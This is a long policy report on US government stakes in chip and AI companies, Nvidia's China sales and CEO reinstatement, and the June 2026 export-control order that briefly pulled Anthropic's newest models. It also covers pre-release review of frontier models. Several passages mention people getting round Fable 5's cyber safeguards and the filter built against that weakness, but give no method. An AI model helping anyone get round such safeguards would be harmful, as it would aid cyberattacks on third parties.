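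The government will hold a minority, non-controlling stake in each of the July and October companies, and its October stakes will carry no votes. It would have little influence as a shareholder in GlobalFoundries anyway, because its stake is roughly 2 per cent, according to CBS News, while Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government, holds about 73 per cent, according to The National.

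Congress had appropriated $11 billion for research, largely to fund shared institutions such as a national centre where many companies could develop and test new chips. The Biden administration gave most of it to Natcast, a non-profit organisation with 200 member companies and universities. In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled Natcast's $7.4 billion award, saying that officials had set it up illegally. GAO found that the department then began funding individual companies instead, without a detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. The department agreed to draw up plans.

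The law gives some support for buying shares in small chip firms, because it requires the department to create an investment fund for start-ups in partnership with the private sector. This is a clearer legal basis than the one for converting Intel's grants into shares. But GAO reports that by May 2026 the department had not brought in private partners and had no timetable for doing so.

### The Pentagon's stakes

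The Pentagon buys shares too, mostly in mining and metals. In July 2025 it agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials, which produces rare-earth magnets used in motors and missiles, in return for preferred stock that it can convert into ordinary shares and a ten-year warrant. The Pentagon also agreed to take 10 per cent of the exploration company Trilogy Metals for $35.6 million, and joined private investors in a $2.15 billion deal with Korea Zinc.

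None of these companies builds AI models, but one of the Pentagon's deals resembles the relationship that critics fear in AI. In April 2026 the defence contractor L3Harris announced that the Pentagon had completed a $1 billion investment in its missile unit. L3Harris will keep more than 80 per cent of the unit. The Pentagon therefore has a financial interest in a company from which it buys weapons.

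### Why the counts differ

In October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations counted 43 deals worth about $30 billion. The Cato Institute counted 41 companies by December. In February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies put the total at about $10 billion.

The figures differ partly because the February one, most of which was the Intel deal, came before the quantum letters and the missile investment. The groups also count different things. GlobalFoundries' quantum award and July letter, for example, could count as one company or two deals. The Council includes warrants the government may never use and deals it has announced but not closed.

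The counts also depend on whether they include deals by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests in projects abroad. According to The National, Cato's count was 30 when the Council's was 39. Cato had left out the corporation's deals because a 2018 law already allowed the agency to buy shares. Leaving them out suits Cato's interest in what the Trump administration has done without new authority from Congress, but the Council's broader count is a better guide to everything the government may own.

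None of these totals gives the holdings' current value, which depends mostly on Intel's share price. No single office manages the holdings. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Wall Street Journal that Washington's portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

### Shares in the companies that build AI models

OpenAI brought the idea of public shareholdings in AI companies to the administration in 2025. According to Semafor, Sam Altman first imagined a mix of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts the government created for children. A *public wealth fund* of this kind would own shares on citizens' behalf and pass on some of the returns.

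OpenAI reportedly offered 5 per cent of the company, which would be worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That is almost five times what the government agreed to pay for its Intel shares, and about $125 for each person in the United States. However, the stake would be wealth on paper. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that AI companies spend their profits instead of paying them to shareholders, and he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time".

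In June 2026 President Trump said he would soon bring together "the top 12 or 15 executives" to discuss the industry "giving back something to the public". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put company shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Officials would probably have less influence over the companies if the shares went into millions of children's accounts than if a government fund kept them. Lutnick's version would also require reviving a plan that the administration dropped in 2025 because of worries about the national debt.

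Most of the industry was unenthusiastic, and executives at Microsoft and Meta rejected the idea in the weeks around Trump's remarks. Anthropic was more open to the general aim, and had mentioned sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for citizens in a policy paper that month. Some Republican senators were also doubtful. Cynthia Lummis called the proposal a "head-scratcher", and John Kennedy said he trusted AI executives "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom".

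The government also has no obvious way to pay for shares in the frontier AI companies. It obtained Intel's shares in exchange for grants, but the AI companies have no such grants. Semafor expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to seek valuations of around $1 trillion when they go public, so even a 5% stake in each would cost about $100 billion in total. A company might give shares away for goodwill or under pressure. Another option is a one-time tax, but Congress would have to approve it and is sceptical.

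In mid-June the talks were at an early stage. Officials had made no decisions, and the meeting with executives had not taken place. That same week the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which made the industry even warier. By early December the administration had not announced a stake in any frontier AI company, and attention had moved to Nvidia.

### The government's cut of chip sales to China

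The government already had a financial interest in Nvidia's sales, though not through shares. Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China because they could help the Chinese military. In 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia resume some sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. The arrangement covered the H20 chip and probably brought in little. Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero during 2025.

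The current version covers a more powerful chip, the H200. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse such exports and began judging each application separately.

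The charge now takes the form of a tariff. The chips must pass through the United States for independent testing before they go to China, and the government collects 25 per cent when they enter. The government may have chosen this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists other conditions, including a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to customers in the United States. The same rules cover similar chips from Nvidia's rival AMD.

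Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The tariff would have raised about $600 million if it had applied to the full price of every chip. On 17 November, however, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments and excluded them from its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The tariff remains in place but raises nothing from these chips while shipments are stopped.

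A government that earns money from each licensed sale has a reason to license more of them, which conflicts with the security purpose of the controls. The sums are too small to matter much to the federal budget, so they probably don't drive the policy. The tariff may even discourage some purchases by making the chips more expensive. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defends the sales on other grounds, saying that controlled exports will "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The more lasting problem is that the arrangement attached a payment to a security decision.

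### The removal and return of Nvidia's chief executive

US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies doing so.

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to do so, according to company filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

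Trump and Vice President JD Vance had spent the weekend working on Huang's return, speaking repeatedly with him, Nvidia's directors and their lawyers, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. They told the board that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not object to his return. The two sides also went over the wording of the message Trump would post afterwards. Semafor reported that Trump joined a board meeting by telephone, which he has not confirmed.

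Trump took credit for the decision, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*. John Coffee, who teaches corporate law at Columbia University, said the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House".

Other evidence suggests the directors were less passive. CBS News reports that by the end of the week in which Jones ruled out Huang's return, they were telling the White House they were serious about it. They had business reasons to reconsider, as Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply and prominent technology executives supported Huang. They also needed to know whether the government considered him a security risk, which they could learn only from the government. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* quotes a statement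 in which Nvidia acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government". It is impossible to tell whether the board would have reinstated Huang without Trump's campaign.

The assurances were also less complete than Trump suggested. They did not cover Alice Huang, and the FBI and the Justice Department continued to examine possible export violations involving Megaspeed. Earlier in the year Secretary of State Marco Rubio had prepared a classified memo warning about the relationship, and his allies told CBS News that he had private concerns about Huang's return. Attorney General Todd Blanche, whose department had supplied one of the assurances, would not say on television whether Huang had been cleared, although Trump had already called him "exonerated".

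Trump owned Nvidia shares throughout. HotNews.ro's *Intervenția fără precedent pentru un președinte american pe care Trump a făcut-o* reports that his latest financial disclosure shows up to 370,000 of them on 30 September. It also cites a Financial Times calculation that they gained as much as $15 million on the day Huang returned. IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock* reports that he had also bought shares a week before his government approved a large sale of the company's chips to China.

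A White House spokesman denied any conflict of interest and told CBS News that outside financial institutions manage the president's investments independently. Independent management would rebut the charge that he chose when to buy. It does less to remove the conflict, because Trump knows from his disclosures that he owns the shares. His wish to protect the stock market and the AI industry could explain his intervention without any personal motive.

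### Talk of a stake in Nvidia

On the day Huang returned, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. On 1 December Semafor cited senior officials who said his comments "should be taken seriously". Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia.

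An Intel-style exchange would not work for Nvidia because, as The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reports, the government has given the company no comparable grants. Buying the shares would be far too expensive without money from Congress. Nvidia's market value was about $5.7 trillion in May, so a tenth of the company would have cost about $570 billion, more than 60 times the price of the Intel stake.

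The government's other powers are therefore the most likely means of obtaining a stake. Primack (2026) argues in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that Trump now has leverage over Huang and has already shown that he can push the board around. This is plausible, since a government lawyer warned Intel of consequences if it refused a government stake. But Nvidia is much stronger than Intel was in 2025. It has no unpaid grants to lose, and members of both parties would examine any such deal closely.

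### An owner that also regulates and buys

Supporters of these stakes make two main arguments, and the one about returns is easier to test. Shares give taxpayers part of the gain if a company succeeds, as the Intel stake has on paper, and many small stakes in risky start-ups could do well overall even if many of the companies fail.

However, a company that gives the government shares worth as much as its grant receives less help than the size of the grant suggests. USA Rare Earth gave the Commerce Department $277 million of shares for $277 million of direct funding, according to GAO, and warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. Taking shares protects taxpayers, but it makes the grant resemble an ordinary share purchase, so the department has to explain why a private investor would not have bought the shares.

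The argument about secure supply is stronger for some companies than for others. China dominates rare-earth processing and could cut off exports, so an American producer has value beyond its profits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies accepts that the investments could reduce such risks but warns of cronyism and poorly performing companies. But the funding builds the mine or chip plant, and ownership helps only if it attracts more funds or stops the company from leaving, as the warrant on Intel's foundry is meant to do.

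Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute criticised the government's shareholdings, telling CBS News that it is supposed to be a referee and now has "a personal stake in the teams". The Commerce Department's conflict of interest between owning Intel shares and regulating exports now extends to the other chip firms in which it holds shares. Non-voting shares prevent officials from running a company, but the shares still lose value when a rule or a lost contract hurts the company.

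The conflict of interest would be far greater with the companies that build AI models. If the government had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $42.6 billion, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the decision would have hurt a competitor of a company the government partly owned. The stake would have been worth more than 200 times the $200 million ceiling on each company's prototype contract. Officials might have reached the same decision for good reasons, but Anthropic's lawyers would have had another motive to allege in court.

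Equal government stakes in every leading AI company would remove the financial reason to favour one over another. They would also give the government a reason to avoid safety rules that reduce the industry's profits. An independent fund manager could keep the shares away from the officials who write those rules, and so could Bessent's plan to spread the shares among children's accounts.

The government already shares in the success of American companies through the 21 per cent federal tax on their profits. That tax treats competitors alike, and Congress can raise it. A stake is easier for a president to arrange because he can negotiate with one company at a time, but this also invites suspicion of favouritism.

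### Scrutiny in Congress

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take over in January. Some Democrats had already asked for documents on the government's stakes in MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals. They want to know whether government ownership influences permits and other regulatory decisions, and what happens to public money if an investment fails. DeHaven expects them to look into "the equity stakes in particular".

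The Nvidia affair has drawn in Republicans as well. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vance had offered to put officials in touch with the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with export controls. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said he would demand that the company preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

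Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had increased profits by putting national security at risk "and why our government let him do that". Lutnick is the official best placed to answer, because his department enforces the export controls and holds the Intel shares. He agreed to testify, withdrew, and then agreed again. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

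## The June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop supplying both models to foreigners. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The Commerce Department had used the same powers for years to control exports of advanced AI chips, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

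Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies would voluntarily share new models with the government. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models without a licensing law, which the administration denies.

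### From launch to shutdown in three days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with its heaviest safeguards so far against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's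 older models stayed available.

The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards to carry out cyberattacks, and that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could already do what the evidence showed. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

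Anthropic stood to benefit from this view, but others shared it. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the warning came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. That partner was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Sacks said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only after the company refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'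 triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official who gave a similar account. Anthropic's two public statements don't mention such a request.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on sensitive civilian technology, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled drawings to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the company has exported the drawings to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rules, but companies incorporated abroad are, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

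Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of everyone who logged in. It had no reliable way to do that in real time, and the directive took effect immediately, with violations carrying criminal penalties. The company chose to switch off the models for everyone, including Americans.

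Rozenshtein saw a further problem in the ban on foreign employees. Anthropic relies on foreign researchers, and the rule could have kept some of them away from the model they needed to repair. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted the company's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, can send one to tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first proposing a public rule. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

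The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Rozenshtein considered this basis at least plausible on its face and stronger than the one for the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation.

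Neither ground fully covers the order. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a broad restriction, though it accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis to the fear of foreign intelligence services.

It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the bureau lacked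 that power.

Commerce could respond by pointing to *distillation*, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough replies can reproduce much of a model, access to them begins to resemble access to the technology. Harvard Law Review rejects this argument by analogy with ordinary software. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

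Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory, that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That could justify controls on those answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless states the government's case well. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe a dangerous capability is leaking abroad, the cautious course is to stop it first and settle the technical merits afterwards. That is how an emergency power should work, but the argument assumes that what officials stopped was an export.

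Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). On 18 June, Representative Sam Liccardo had asked Lutnick about the decision's legal basis and procedure in his *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. The controls ended a week later, leaving little for the court to cancel, so the legal question may remain unresolved until the department issues another such directive.

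### What Anthropic agreed to

Talks at the Commerce Department were under way by Monday 15 June, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption extended to their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials could check a short list of users far more easily than the general public, which may explain why the version with fewer safeguards came back before the public one.

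Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on Reuters, his letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic's own statement is more specific about later models:

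- When a new model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give chosen agencies early access to the model and its safeguards. The agencies can run their own tests before a broad release, with Anthropic's engineers alongside them.
- It will tell officials about significant misuse and ways around its safeguards, let them test the repairs, and show them its threat reports before publication.
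- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government a significant amount of computing power.
- It will help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of the commitments continued existing practice, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing new models for nearly two years. US officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but this early access did not protect the company from the directive. The commitments include more testing but no guarantee that a model that passes will stay on the market.

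Anthropic did not publicly agree to wait for approval. Its statement sets no period for the tests and doesn't explain what happens if officials object to a release. Anthropic is under pressure to heed such objections because Lutnick, at the end of his letter, reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition would let him act even if Anthropic had kept every promise. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for a new ban and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

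The settlement also had a drawback for users. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the reported weakness, but it flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

None of the published commitments concerns Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This counts against the idea that the Commerce Department was helping the Pentagon win its contract dispute, although the full terms are not public. However, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the directive as proof that he had been right to exclude the company. Lutnick addressed his last letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, instead of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Asked in early September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick answered, "We trust Anthropic." He added, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

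### The voluntary framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to build a system for reviewing the most powerful models. The government runs classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".

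Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to *trusted partners*, organisations that receive it early to strengthen their defences. The developer can also help officials choose these partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, although news reports usually describe the period as running up to public release.

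The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys models from the same companies and was defending its exclusion of one of them in court when Trump signed the order. A developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision could not use the order to challenge it, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing them. This is weaker than a bar on licensing, which is how a White House official later cited it. It only stops officials from using the section as authority for a licensing scheme, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without contradicting the order's text, though the demand fitted its spirit badly.

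### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The company had been showing them to officials for about a month. On 26 June it opened them only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer and that the launch was limited to around 20.

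Altman called the limited preview "bad news" on X and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The company had known it might need to stagger the release but had not expected limits this severe. It accepted them as the quickest route to a wide release, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

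CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers were in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

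*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the restriction on OpenAI showed the government had not singled out Anthropic. The treatment was still unequal, since Anthropic received a binding order after launch and OpenAI received a request before it. Sacks's account would explain the difference, because he says officials first made a request to Anthropic too and issued the order only when it refused. But if Sacks is right, companies know that refusing such a request may lead to an order, which makes the request much less voluntary than it sounds.

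### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system normally requires permission before a product goes on sale, sets a known standard for applicants and penalises anyone who sells without a licence. None of the government's three measures has all of these features.

| | Directive to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release | Before release to trusted partners |
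| Legal force | Binding, with criminal penalties | None stated | None |
| Public standard | None | None | None; tests are classified |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then listed organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners | Trusted partners chosen with the government |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single measure is a licensing regime. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together the measures amount to one, because the directive to Anthropic is an implicit threat behind every later request. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same view earlier. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), he recalls predicting when Trump signed the executive order that it would lead to involuntary pre-approval. Critics can also point to Lutnick's own wording.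 When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Just Security argues that the executive order creates no permit system and could not lawfully create one, because it invokes no statute that would allow it. It predicts that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. The legal argument is sound but less reassuring in practice. The export directive did rest on a statute, though the fit was doubtful, and it achieved its purpose in 18 days, before any court could be expected to rule. A company losing sales every day has good reason to settle rather than wait for a ruling.

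The evidence supports a limited version of the critics' claim. Twice in one month, a leading AI company could not offer its best model to the public until officials were satisfied, much as if it needed a licence. Yet both models reached the public within three weeks, neither company is known to have accepted limits on its model's output, and no standing rule requires companies to apply for approval. The government can decide case by case whether to block a release, which is harder for a company to plan around than a licence with published conditions.

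Much of the criticism targets this arbitrariness more than the idea of review. One critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing. Days before the directive, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated that position on the night of the shutdown and asked for a transparent process set by statute.

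The Center for American Progress likewise accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president with a record of punishing opponents making such decisions in secret. With no public rules, officials could give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other, or delay one company's release to help a competitor. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

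Others see the executive order as useful groundwork. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. But a classified test would have to become public in some form before companies could prepare for it or judges could review its results.

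### How the framework has worked since August

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and called industry representatives to a meeting three days later. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it.

Companies have taken part in the government's reviews. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published in September. But nobody has to disclose a review, so outsiders cannot count the models the government has examined or learn whether it asked for changes or delays. Altman's remark is weak evidence of how well the process works, since a company with more models to submit has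 reason not to criticise it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit watchdog, sued in September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The watchdog then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies joining the related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners and the programme's legal authority.

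On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, claiming that the law exempted them all from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. There is a fair case for withholding the tests, because they could show an attacker which abilities worry officials most. It is harder to see how naming the legal authority for a voluntary programme would endanger anyone.

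CAISI, the US body that tests AI models, has been renamed to include "superintelligence". It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its safety reports, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story published by N+. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

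Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, or that officials will soften them to suit the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to increase its funding.

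Congress may force disclosure of some of this after Democrats take control in January. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some of the incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' powers.

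## How users and governments outside the United States are affected

The June directive cut off customers in every country from two of Anthropic's models, although the government's stated concerns were about China, Russia and a few others. *Third-country users* are people, companies and governments that rely on American AI but are neither American nor adversaries of the United States. They had no part in the decision and no way to appeal it.

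Users and governments outside the United States face four risks. They could lose access to American AI systems. US agencies can lawfully obtain foreigners' data from American companies. The limits that AI companies negotiate with the Pentagon may protect only Americans. Finally, a supplier may depend on a government other than their own as its owner or main customer.

### Losing access to a model

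Most customers use frontier models as online services that run in the supplier's or a cloud provider's data centres. The US government can therefore cut off a foreign customer without having power over it, by ordering the American supplier to stop. It used export controls to do this in June 2026. It can also use sanctions, which forbid American companies to provide services to anyone on a government list.

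US sanctions led to an earlier dispute over Microsoft's services to the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected.

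Both accounts could be true, because Smith was talking about the court as an institution and accepted that one official had lost his service. He left open whether Microsoft or the court's own staff had disconnected him. Later in 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

The Khan case affected far fewer people than the June shutdown, but it is more worrying in that no technical repair could end Trump's sanctions, because they punished Khan for his official decisions. The export controls on Anthropic applied to every foreigner, but Lutnick lifted them after 18 days, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and made commitments.

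The practical harm in June is easy to overstate, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) does describe severe disruption at European institutions that had built the models into their research. The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that hospitals and companies in Britain had been testing the technology, according to mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026). Interrupting a test does much less harm than withdrawing a service that patients already depend on.

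Contracts gave these customers little protection. A study of AI suppliers' standard terms by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, cited in Solicitors Journal (2026), found that many suppliers reserve the right to suspend a service where the law requires it. They often treat a government order as *force majeure*, an event outside their control that excuses them from performing the contract, but the customer usually still has to pay.

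Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as notice of a suspension, a duty to restore service quickly, a lower fee if the service falls back to a weaker model, and a right to leave without penalty. These clauses reduce the harm from a shutdown, but they cannot require a supplier to break American law. Microsoft went further in April 2025, promising to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe and to put that promise in its contracts with European governments. A court challenge could take weeks or months, but Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June directive.

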